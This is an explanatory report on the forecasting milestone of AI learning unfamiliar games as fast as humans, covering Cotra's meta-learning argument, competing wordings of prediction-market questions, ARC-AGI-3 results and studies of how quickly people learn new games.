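# Learning new games as fast as humans: a meta-learning milestone for AI forecasting

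## What the milestone is and why forecasters chose it

The milestone is for an AI agent to learn a game it has never seen about as fast as a person who is also new to it. Some forecasters use it to judge how near transformative AI is, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The milestone concerns speed of learning, so a program that beats every human at chess may still be far from reaching it. The people interested in it mostly work on timelines, which are forecasts, usually probability distributions, of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the reasoning in a 2020 draft report.

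### The basic ideas

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. For example, in a game where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, an RL agent starts by moving the paddle at random. Sometimes it hits the ball by luck and gets a point. After thousands of these lucky hits, it moves the paddle toward the ball fairly reliably.

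Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. If one player needs ten minutes of practice at the paddle game to keep the ball up for a minute, and another needs forty hours, the first is 240 times as sample-efficient at that level of play.

Transfer means using what an agent learned on some tasks to do better on different ones. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of transfer within a game and between games. A player who finds out what a mushroom does on one level of Super Mario can use that knowledge on the next level. A player who has mastered one platformer (a game of running and jumping between ledges) will pick up another quickly, even though the characters, levels and some of the rules are different.

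People often use three more terms interchangeably because their meanings overlap. Few-shot learning is learning a task from a handful of examples or attempts, as when a player falls into a pit twice and clears it on the third try. In-context learning is improving at a task from experience held in the model's working input or memory, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. For example, a language model playing a puzzle game might press a key, see a block slide two cells, write that down, and use the note twenty turns later. If its notes were deleted, the model would lose what it had learned about the game.

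Meta-learning is training on many tasks so that the agent learns new ones faster. Suppose a developer gives an agent a different game in every training episode and rewards it for how well it is playing after an hour. Memorising any one game does the agent little good, because that game won't come back. The agent earns reward by learning a good way to find out how a new game works, such as trying each button once, watching what moves, and treating whatever ended the last attempt as dangerous. "Few-shot" describes how little experience the agent needed, "in-context" describes where it keeps what it learned, and "meta-learning" describes how it acquired the ability. An agent could show all three in the same hour of play.

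### Three achievements that look alike

A headline saying that an AI has "learned to play" some game can refer to very different feats.

The most familiar achievement in game-playing AI is playing a game well after vast practice. Ying and colleagues point out that the well-known agents for Atari games, Go and StarCraft trained over millions or billions of steps inside a fixed environment, and that their superhuman scores mostly reflect that training. A high score can also hide which skills the agent has. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives the example of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the team battle game Dota. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but the agent became strong while training with a planning horizon of only about two minutes. Its very fast, precise fighting made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

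Learning a single game is harder with little practice. An agent that starts from nothing and plays a game decently after a couple of hours has a sample efficiency comparable to a person's. But if its designers erase what it has learned before every game, it will learn the fiftieth no faster than the first. Its efficiency comes entirely from the algorithm they wrote, not from experience with earlier games.

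The milestone is learning any new game with little practice by drawing on earlier games and other past experience. This use of past experience makes it a test of meta-learning and transfer. It also makes the comparison with people natural, since everyone brings prior knowledge to a video game. Even someone who has never held a controller knows that unsupported things fall and that a creature moving straight at them is probably a threat.

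Ying and colleagues put the advantage of prior experience into Bayesian terms. Call Ω₁ the player's model of the particular game in hand: what the objects are, what the buttons do, what is fatal. Call Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on the more abstract layers above it, such as how platformers tend to work, or how solid objects behave. After some observations e, the player's belief in a whole stack of models Ω follows

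P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) · P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) · … · P(Ωₙ | Ωₙ₊₁)

The first factor on the right measures how well a guess about this game fits what has happened on the screen. The other factors measure how plausible the guess was beforehand, given what the player already knew. If the upper layers contain nothing useful, the player has to rely on the first factor alone and needs a great many observations to pick out the right guess. A player who already suspects that spikes hurt needs to touch one spike at most. People also learn faster by choosing actions whose results will separate one guess from another, which Ying and colleagues compare to a scientist designing experiments.

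### Cotra's argument

Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she explained that her working definition of "transformative" was making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. She included the argument about learning because it had a large effect on the estimate.

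Cotra saw two broad ways for a single model to speed up growth that much. It might automate a wide range of jobs, which would require learning new skills on the job about as efficiently as the workers it replaced. Or it might speed up research and development more than tenfold, as a kind of automated scientist. It would then have to work in a complex research field with very little human help, because human researchers couldn't keep pace with it. Either way, the model would keep encountering things that its training data did not fully cover, so Cotra concluded that it would probably need to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person.

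The learning algorithms people write by hand are far from learning this fast. The standard one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), measures a network's error on some data and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. Professional players generally train for a few years at StarCraft or Dota. DeepMind trained its StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, on 400,000 subjective years of play (years as the agent would experience them), and OpenAI trained its Dota agent, OpenAI Five, on 7,000. Assuming a professional trains for four years, the agents needed about 100,000 and 1,750 times as much practice, respectively. Cotra also cites OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job.

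She thinks the gap exists because people reason about what a particular piece of information means and change their minds accordingly, while SGD applies the same kind of update to every data point. Because researchers had used SGD for decades without dramatically improving its sample efficiency, she thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would directly write an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a human.

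An obvious objection to these ratios is that they count a professional's years of StarCraft but leave out childhood and the evolution that produced a brain capable of learning the game. Cotra more or less accepts this objection and builds on it. If evolution slowly produced a fast learner, SGD might do the same. In meta-learning, developers would use SGD, a slow, hand-written algorithm, to search for a model that has its own, much faster way of learning.

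She thought natural selection had shaped brain architecture, motivation, attention and childhood development over hundreds of millions of generations, partly for the ability to learn. Her evidence was that animals can master tasks their ancestors never faced. Dogs, for example, learn over months to guide blind people or find drugs.

The computation needed for training rises with what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective time, it takes to tell whether a change to a model made it better at a task. For a model that predicts text, one word may be enough. In her interview with Filan, she gave longer examples: a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, an hour on a maths problem with the answer in the back of the book, and an animal's whole life up to the point where it has or hasn't reproduced. To find out which of two models is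 better at learning skills that take an hour to learn, a developer has to let both spend an hour learning, which yields a single data point.

If evolution is the guide, the horizon for meta-learning might be months or years. Cotra's median estimate of the computation required was about 10³¹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) if short horizons were enough, and about 10³⁸, ten million times more, if training needed long ones.

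So it was worth knowing whether anyone had got meta-learning to work on long tasks. In July 2020, Cotra knew of no strong demonstration on any behaviour that takes a person several minutes or more to learn, such as playing a new video game. GPT-3 had just become famous for few-shot learning, but she did not count it because the tasks mostly involved very little new learning. A person would know how to do most of them from the description alone and could finish them in under a minute.

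Cotra leaned toward the view that no model had learned new games as fast as humans because nobody had paid to train one, not because the task was very hard. Her rough estimate was that training one would have cost about $200 million in 2020, for a product without much commercial value. She also used the lack of such a model as evidence against one of her six hypotheses, the Genome Anchor, under which a transformative model might need only about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. If that were right, training a fast learner of games should have cost only a few million dollars. People had tried meta-learning without producing one, so she gave the hypothesis less weight.

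### How much the argument can bear

The inefficiency of SGD was well documented. The argument's weak point is the premise that a transformative model must learn like a person. Cotra limited this premise at the time to a single model having a transformative impact on its own. She expected that models trained only on short tasks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service and routine coding.

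She also listed ways training might get around long horizons. People can reward a promising step immediately instead of waiting years for the outcome, much as adults praise small children for brushing their teeth. Long decisions can come from chains of short reasoning steps. Skills that a model learns on short problems may also carry over to long ones. She reported, without committing to it, the view that predicting text would give a model such useful concepts that it would need very little further training for almost anything else. People who held that view had much less reason to expect a meta-learning phase that needed a lot of compute.

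In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue recorded by Habryka, Cotra later conceded that transformative AI could probably arrive without human-like in-context learning. The milestone still mattered to her and the two other forecasters in the dialogue. Their median dates for automating nearly all remote work ranged from 4 to 40 years away, but all three would have moved to substantially earlier dates if they had seen an AI trained on one genre of game quickly learn another. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 exchange in Asterisk between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, still treats better-than-expected transfer or meta-learning as something to watch for.

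These positions are consistent. If fast learning is helpful for transformative AI but not required, then its absence is only weak evidence that transformative AI is not close. Achieving it would still be evidence that one of the harder obstacles had been overcome.

### Why games

For a forecasting milestone, games have some practical advantages over other things a person can learn in minutes or hours, such as knitting or a new branch of mathematics.

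Ying and colleagues note that games have clear rules, goals and feedback, yet still require planning, learning and abstraction. This combination is rare, because tests that can be marked exactly are often dull and the interesting parts of most jobs are hard to mark. Games also give feedback during play, so an observer can follow how a player learns as well as how good the player becomes.

Games are repeatable. A thousand people and a thousand copies of an agent can start from the same opening screen. Software can log every move they make, a record with no equivalent in a static exam, and these logs make it possible to compare how fast they learn. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30 Day Learnings* notes that interactive tests in general can record how many actions a player took to reach the goal, as well as whether the player reached it.

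A small studio can also invent a new game, choose its rules and keep it off the internet, whereas no examiner can invent a new natural language for each candidate. Ying and colleagues require more than new levels or artwork. They define a novel game as one whose rules, mechanics or objectives are unknown at the start, so the player has to infer them by playing.

The time needed to learn a game also matters. Cotra thought a typical person needs several hours to learn an unfamiliar video game well. That is far longer than GPT-3's one-minute tasks and far shorter than an apprenticeship, so learning a game tests for the missing ability at a price somebody might pay.

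The same qualities limit what a result can prove, because most work has no running score and can't be restarted after a mistake. An agent might become excellent at learning things that give quick, clear feedback and stay poor at learning things that don't. In 2020, by Cotra's account, hardly anyone had a commercial reason to build a fast learner of games, so a model that learned them quickly would probably have had a general ability to learn. Once a game benchmark offers prizes and publicity, developers have a reason to train for it directly, which makes a high score weaker evidence of that general ability.

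A separate line of research arrived at nearly the same test by starting from a definition of intelligence. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how well it already performs particular tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, built its latest benchmark on that idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games that give the player no rules and no stated goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. The designers aimed for games that a person can finish within about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes, which is at the short end of what Cotra had in mind.

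### Where things stand in late 2026

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its best overall score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the more favourable kind of harness.

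The milestone is partly met, because an AI now learns unfamiliar short, turn-based puzzle games in no more actions than a person needs. ARC-AGI-3's games are also deterministic and closed-ended, meaning the same action always has the same effect and there is a fixed goal to find. The evidence is much less settled for games that run in real time, last for many hours, or come from commercial studios.

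## Wording the milestone so that it can be settled

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence for settling a question about short puzzle games, but it provides little evidence for settling one about real-time shooters. Since 2016, forecasters have published several versions of the milestone in surveys, prediction markets and a public bet. The versions differ in which games count, how much practice the agent gets, which person it has to match, and what it may have trained on beforehand, so the same agent can pass one version and fail another.

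### Cotra's thought experiment and Barnett's market

The version closest to Cotra's original argument comes from the 2023 dialogue that Habryka recorded between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Cotra asked Erdil to imagine that a developer uses RL to train an AI to learn new video games. In each training episode, the AI plays a game it has never seen, and its reward is its score. The training games might be platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels (illustrated stories in which the player mostly reads and picks from menus). The developer then gives the AI a first-person shooter, a type of game it has never played, and it gets "decent" after about "a subjective hour of messing around". Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would change his forecast substantially.

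This wording worked in conversation because all three knew Cotra was after transfer across a wide gap. But it would be hard to bet on, because Cotra didn't say whose standard "decent" refers to or whether the game pauses while the agent thinks.

The same three people ran into trouble with a looser phrase within minutes. Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario in which, by the third stage, a model could play board games and some video games "decently on the first try". When they tried to put probabilities on the stages, one participant asked how the developers had trained the model, and whether it had practised on many very similar games. Another had assumed that the games would mostly resemble ones the model had seen, in which case success would show only mild transfer. They agreed that it would be tricky to decide whether the stages had happened.

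Peter Barnett turned Cotra's version into a Manifold question, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*. Manifold is a site where users bet play money, and the price of a "yes" serves as a probability. Barnett replaced "decent" with human-level performance after an hour in the new game. If the level was unclear, he would ask three people who knew the game and go with the majority.

He also loosened the terms so that the AI only had to be new to the type of game. It did not need RL training or experience with other video games. In March 2025 he added that success in one new type would be enough.

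Dropping the RL requirement was sensible, since it let in general-purpose models and the milestone is about learning, however the system was built. But eligibility then depends heavily on the word "played". A language model may have read thousands of guides to shooters without ever playing one, and on a plain reading it would qualify. A commenter on the forum post *Oh no, OpenAI hasn't been meaningfully advancing the frontier for a couple of months* raised the opposite problem, that if the AI has trained on a wide range of games, someone might have to invent a genre to find one it doesn't know.

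Barnett also didn't say which human sets the human level. After an hour with a new shooter, someone who has never played one before is much easier to match than someone who has played them for years.

Manifold's traders gave the question 39% in April 2025 and 26% by the middle of that year, but there were only 56 of them, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. The deadline passed at the end of 2025. Frontier models did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 three months later, so it is very doubtful that AI had a general ability to learn new games by the deadline. That result doesn't quite rule out a "yes", because Barnett required only one success in one genre.

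### Games picked at random

A single success can come from a lucky choice of game. The blogger Scott Alexander dealt with this by asking about randomly selected games in his Manifold question, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*. The AI has to handle a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators, and its programmers get days rather than months to connect it to a game. More than half the time, it has to play at least as well as an amateur, with neither having practiced the game.

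Alexander notes that the unpractised amateur might play very badly. In a hard game, this makes the first part of the test very easy to pass. For example, if a newcomer to a flight simulator crashes within a minute, an AI that does the same has matched the newcomer.

Alexander added a condition that the AI's rate of improvement must be "not too far off" the amateur's. Without this condition, the market would barely test learning. An AI that improves ten times more slowly than the amateur still passes and one that improves millions of times more slowly fails, but Alexander doesn't say where between those two the line falls.

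The traders have found plenty of other gaps:

- Does the game run in real time, or may the AI think for as long as it likes between frames?
- Who is an amateur? One trader pointed out that the word covers both a random seven-year-old and an adult with thousands of hours in similar games.
- What may the harness do? It might pass on the image a player would see, or it might supply a list of enemy coordinates, or even aim the gun.
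- More than half of what? By one trader's guess, about half the games on Steam, the online shop for PC games, are odd visual novels with hardly any gameplay.

Traders have already disagreed about a real case. A developer spent what looked like a few days connecting Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to the online role-playing game RuneScape. One trader thought it played as competently as an amateur. Another replied that it was only carrying out small tasks its user gave it. The second trader would have been convinced if it had finished a whole questline from one instruction.

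The rate of improvement also raises a dispute about how to measure time. A trader on Manifold observed that a developer could run many copies of an AI in parallel, so that it improved quickly in real time while using far more game time than any person. Another trader suggested counting time inside the game, so that sixty copies that each play for a minute and share what they learn have used an hour. The first trader accepted this, but then worried that an AI might keep pace with a person for an hour or so and stall when its working memory filled up.

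A question that circulated among forecasters in 2020 also used games drawn at random from a large, varied collection, such as "a representative sample of Steam". The games had to be absent from the AI's training data, and the AI had to play each one about as well as a casual player trying it for the first time. The question did not require the AI to improve, so it could have crashed in a flight simulator and still met the standard if a first-time player would usually crash too.

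One forecaster in that discussion gave it a 38% chance by the end of 2026 but had a median date of 2040, because they thought progress at the time depended on buying much more computing power each year. That could not go on for long, so if the AI hadn't arrived by about 2026, they thought it would probably have to wait for new ideas.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024) sets out a public bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The fourth of its ten tasks also involves new games. An AI must pick up "the basics of almost any new video game" in minutes or hours, and then solve original puzzles set in that game. The puzzles are a good addition because an AI can't solve them by recalling a walkthrough. But there is no numerical threshold for "almost any" and no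 human score to define "the basics". A panel of judges, chosen by agreement between Marcus and Brundage, will have broad discretion over both terms.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice; Marcus has staked $2,000. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. We can infer very little about games from this forecast, because he could easily lose the bet even if AI can do the video-game task. The other tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

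### The Atari versions

Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s are a standard test for RL agents, and the oldest wordings use them. In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about 32 tasks. One task was to beat professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. Two others were closer to the milestone because they limited the agent's practice to 20 minutes for Atari games and 10 minutes for a random computer game.

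The task without a cap is the one that was achieved early. The median researcher gave it a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. In *Atari early*, Katja Grace (2020) concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible.

Grace had to make several judgment calls to reach that conclusion. Atari made hundreds of games and Agent57 had played 57, but she was willing to generalise because researchers had drawn 50 of the 57 more or less at random from a longer list. The professional testers had practised each game for only about two hours, and she easily found higher scores online for a few games. For eight games, it wasn't clear who had set the baseline.

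The survey defined "feasible" as something one of the best-resourced labs could do within a year if it chose to. Marcus and Brundage similarly ask their judges to decide whether a task is technically possible at modest cost, even if nobody has done it, with a guide figure of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Barnett and Alexander instead asked for an AI that actually exists. A feasibility rule matters if, as Cotra suspected, no one had built a fast learner of games because no one would pay for it. The rule can produce a "yes" without a demonstration, but the judges then have to decide what a lab could have done.

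Grace's result also shows that a question can be settled without measuring learning speed. The testers had two hours of practice, while the agent could practise for as long as DeepMind liked, so the outcome doesn't show whether the milestone was met.

Anthony (2020) did limit the agent's practice in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts. The question has four conditions, including a Turing test and a school maths exam. Another is based on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked doors and scattered keys in which a player can go a long time without scoring. Using the screen and the standard controls, the system must learn the game and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of real-time play.

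A hundred hours is generous, and the game is decades old and so widely written about that a general model would already know something of it. Even so, the game may now decide the whole question. In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted the other three conditions as met, according to Blockchain News. If he is right, the forecast has "general AI" in its title but now depends only on when someone gets a suitable system through one Atari game.

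Metaculus has a stricter version, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes instead of 100 hours. Yet in November 2025 forecasters expected it in April 2026, well before the date they gave for weakly general AI, perhaps partly because that broader question has more conditions. Only 62 people had forecast the stricter question, compared with about 1,700 for the broader one.

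Naming one game makes a question easy to settle, but forecasts for two puzzle games differed by seven years. A group of 18 forecasters expected an AI to win Portal 2 on its first run in 2029, while a group of 7 expected one to reach the main ending of The Talos Principle in 2036. For The Talos Principle, the AI must reach the ending without being told that it is the goal. With so few forecasters, the gap only hints that they consider finding the goal a separate and harder problem.

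### The wordings and their forecasts

| Wording | Games | Practice | Human standard | Prior training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts Atari task, 2016 | All Atari games | No limit | Professional game testers | No game-specific knowledge | 50% by 2026; probably feasible in 2020 |
| Steam question, 2020 | Random, from a large and varied set | None | Casual player on a first try | Anything without those games | One forecaster: 38% by end of 2026, median 2040 |
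| Metaculus' Montezuma condition, 2020 | One named Atari game | Under 100 hours | None; all 24 rooms | No stated limit | October 2027 for all four conditions, as of October 2025 |
| Cotra's thought experiment, 2023 | One genre absent from training | About a subjective hour | "Decent" | RL on other genres | None attached |
| Barnett's market | One new type of game | One hour | Human level, by majority of three if unclear | Anything but playing that type | 26% in mid-2025, for the end of 2025 |
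| Alexander's market | Random and varied; more than half | None | Unpractised amateur, plus rate of improvement | Anything but practice on the game | 43% in June 2026, for 2028 |
| Marcus–Brundage task, 2024 | Almost any new game | Minutes or hours | The basics, plus original puzzles | Some tailoring at modest cost | 17% for Brundage on the whole bet, January 2025 |

Forecasts on the open questions mostly became less optimistic through 2025 and early 2026. Alexander's market on Manifold fell from 65% in January 2025 to 57% that December and 51% in March 2026. In June 2026, Alexander's list of open markets showed it at 43%. On Metaculus, the median date for weakly general AI was February 2027 in June 2025 and October 2027 in October 2025, so the expected wait grew from about 20 months to about 24.

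AI models improved a great deal over the same period, and the traders' comments suggest why that didn't raise the prices. They argued mostly about games that need fast reactions. One trader on Manifold expected a model trained by RL on a few thousand video games to handle these, and another was counting on a small, very fast model. Others thought an AI would be too slow for a shooter unless its harness did the aiming. A fixed deadline also lowers a price as it approaches. All these figures date from before September 2026, when ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's result. That result should raise them somewhat, though less for Alexander's market than the headline might suggest, because turn-based puzzles don't require fast reactions.

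The wording of a question can shift forecasts by years. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to achieve a task within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach a given probability. For the uncapped Atari task, both groups gave a 50% chance within ten years, but the second group gave 90% within 15 years, while the first gave only 60% within 20. Each version had about 20 respondents, so some of the gap could be noise, but Grace reports that the second phrasing produced earlier dates fairly consistently across the survey.

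### One agent under three wordings

A hypothetical agent has trained on thousands of games but never on a shooter. It plays in real time from the screen. In a new game, it starts at about a newcomer's level and improves as fast as a newcomer for two hours, but then its notes fill up and it stops improving.

The AI passes Barnett's test because, an hour into its first shooter, it plays as well as a person who is an hour into theirs. The test doesn't cover performance after that.

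It fails the Montezuma condition. If its notes fill up when it has explored 10 of the 24 rooms, it is allowed to play for another 98 hours but can't learn from them. A much slower agent that needed 90 hours to explore every room would pass. So these two wordings can rank a fast learner and a slow one in opposite orders.

Under Alexander's terms the result depends on something he left open. Say that the agent matches an unpractised amateur in 12 of 20 randomly drawn games, which is more than half. In each of those games, the amateur gains one point an hour and keeps going. The agent gains one point an hour for two hours and then nothing. If play lasts T hours, for T of at least 2, then

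amateur's average rate ÷ agent's average rate = (T ÷ T) ÷ (2 ÷ T) = T ÷ 2

After 10 hours the agent has improved five times more slowly than the amateur, which is within Alexander's tenfold allowance. It reaches that limit at 20 hours, and after 40 hours it has improved twenty times more slowly. Two honest judges could therefore watch the same agent play the same games and disagree, if one stopped before 20 hours and the other after.

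### What a good wording has to fix

Some existing questions already define one or two terms well, and a new one could borrow from them. These are the terms that need an answer before anyone bets:

1. The games. Name the list, the method of drawing from it, the rule for throwing out games with no real play in them, and the share the agent must pass. Games that come out after the agent's training has ended are the safest choice, which is one attraction of Cotra's January 2026 prediction about the then-unreleased Slay the Spire 2.
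2. Prior exposure. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #2*, a question about big-budget games, has a usable rule. The training data may not include frames from the games, but the AI may use any manual or guide that human players can get. For a test of learning by play, it would be better to take the guides away from both sides.
3. The people. The milestone calls for newcomers to the particular game, with a stated amount of experience of other games. "Casual player" can mean something else. In Manifold's *Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play as well as casual player*, a question about family board games, it means someone who often plays similar games and has spent several hours on this one.
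4. Practice. Give the agent and the people the same amount, count it in the same unit, and add together the experience of any copies that share what they learn.
5. The checkpoints. Compare scores at several fixed times, such as ten minutes, one hour and twenty hours, so that an agent can't pass by matching a beginner's first crash or by stopping before its memory fills up.
6. The clock and the controls. Say whether the game waits for the agent, what the harness may show it, and which actions the harness may carry out by itself.
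7. The proof. Decide whether somebody has to demonstrate the agent or a panel may rule that a lab could build one, what the budget is, who the judges are, and when they must decide.

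## Measuring how fast people learn a new game

Using any of these wordings requires measuring how fast people learn. Researchers have done this less often than one might expect, and the best-known human scores, those for Atari games, come from a test that didn't record learning.

### The Atari tester

In 2015 DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), an RL agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, compared it with a professional games tester. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The human baseline is the average score from those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, with the sound off, and couldn't pause, save or reload.

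Many later Atari papers use a human-normalised scale, with this baseline as 100% and random play as 0%. Mnih and colleagues counted scores above 75% as comparable to the tester's, and DQN achieved this on 29 of the 49 games. It had about 38 days of play on each game, around 450 times the tester's practice.

That ratio is a poor guide to how fast people learn, because the baseline records only the tester's level after two hours. Someone who reached that level in ten minutes and then stopped improving would have produced the same number. The tester was also a professional, so we may not learn much from the baseline about anyone else.

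Most critics have instead complained that the tester was too easy to beat. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the world records for 58 Atari games on the usual scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, was only about 4% of the way from random play to the record, though its median of about 200% on the usual scale sounds like twice human ability.

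Toromanoff and colleagues also found that time limits distort the scores. In an easy game like Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it is allowed to play. Later papers often gave agents 30 minutes per episode, while the tester had five, so an agent could get about six times the tester's score in such a game without playing any better. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeats the argument for comparing agents with world records and lists the records for all 57 games in the standard benchmark.

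These critics are right about the word "superhuman". But a world record is an even worse baseline for the milestone, because a record holder may have practised for years. Two hours of practice is about right, though the learning curve is missing.

### Fifteen minutes of Frostbite

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recorded that curve for four games. They picked two games in which people beat an improved version of DQN (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which it beat people (Amidar and Stargunner). They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and gave each person a game they had not played before. Frostbite had 71 players and the others had 18 or 19 each. The players were told which keys they could press and had to work out the rest. They earned $2 for at least 15 minutes of play, plus up to $2 more for a high score.

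People beat random play within the first minute. In three of the four games they reached the professional tester's score within 15 minutes, and in Amidar they were getting close. They took only a few minutes to pass the scores that the agent had reached after 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture they also passed the scores it had reached after 920 hours.

The comparison with the tester slightly favors the players, because the curves show each player's best score so far, while the tester's figure is an average. One lucky episode permanently raises a player's curve. But luck could hardly explain the difference between a few minutes and 115 hours.

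Tsividis and colleagues then varied what people knew before they started Frostbite, in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. Players who got no help averaged 356 points in their first episode. A second group read the game's original manual first and averaged 1,848. A third group watched a competent player for 86 seconds and averaged 1,144. The players without help needed about five minutes of play to match the other two groups.

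A fourth group played a version in which the birds and fish were just blurs. They averaged 417 points, not significantly different from the average in ordinary play. Tsividis and colleagues think this is because knowing about real birds is little use in Frostbite, where birds push the player around. They think people learn quickly because they watch how things behave and build a model of the game. The manual supports this, since it helped players without giving them any moves to copy. The blurring result is weaker evidence, because the ice floes and the igloo were still easy to recognise and scores varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

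The effect of the manual matters when testing an AI, because a model that has read guides to a game may start with the equivalent of five minutes' practice. That is a big advantage in a test that lasts 15 or 20 minutes.

### Hiding what players recognise

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues hid much more from players in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people from Mechanical Turk played each version. Nobody told the players the goal. They had up to 30 minutes and earned $1 for finishing.

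| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
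| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

Of the single changes, adding decoys slowed people down the most. Apparently the most useful thing a player knows is that anything that stands out from the background is worth visiting. Pictures also helped people guess the goal. In the original game nearly everyone got the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. Recognizing a bird in Frostbite doesn't help players plan in this way, which may be why blurring made no difference there while plain blocks hurt players here.

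The 20-minute average for the hardest version is probably too low. So many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to $2.25. If the slowest players were the most likely to quit, the average for those who finished is shorter than it would have been if everyone had finished.

Dubey and colleagues also had to rule out that the altered games were simply harder to process visually. They tested an RL agent with no prior knowledge of keys or ladders on similar versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds made no significant difference to the agent's performance. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many steps, perhaps because of how its vision network worked.

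Prior knowledge can also make people do worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as much.

### The ARC-AGI-3 test sessions

The ARC Prize Foundation ran a much larger study to set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3. It already had data from people who had played preview games online, but it said it couldn't be sure a player's first recorded game was really their first. Some might have practised before logging in.

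The foundation held 90-minute sessions for members of the public several times a week at a testing centre in San Francisco. It didn't select participants for any skill and never mentioned AI to them. They got the same short prompt as the AI models and a list of the available actions. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each person received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for every game solved. People attempted about nine games per session and had one try at each. They could restart the level they were on but couldn't go back to earlier ones. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and the game ended after 30. The foundation threw out the sessions of a few people who had rushed through games with little effort.

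In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, had finished every level on their first try.

This is the basis for the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games. It means that each game can be solved by some people, but a typical person does much worse. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten players solved the game called r11l, while only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Results can vary just as widely within a game. In ka59, three of the ten players finished all seven levels and three didn't finish the first.

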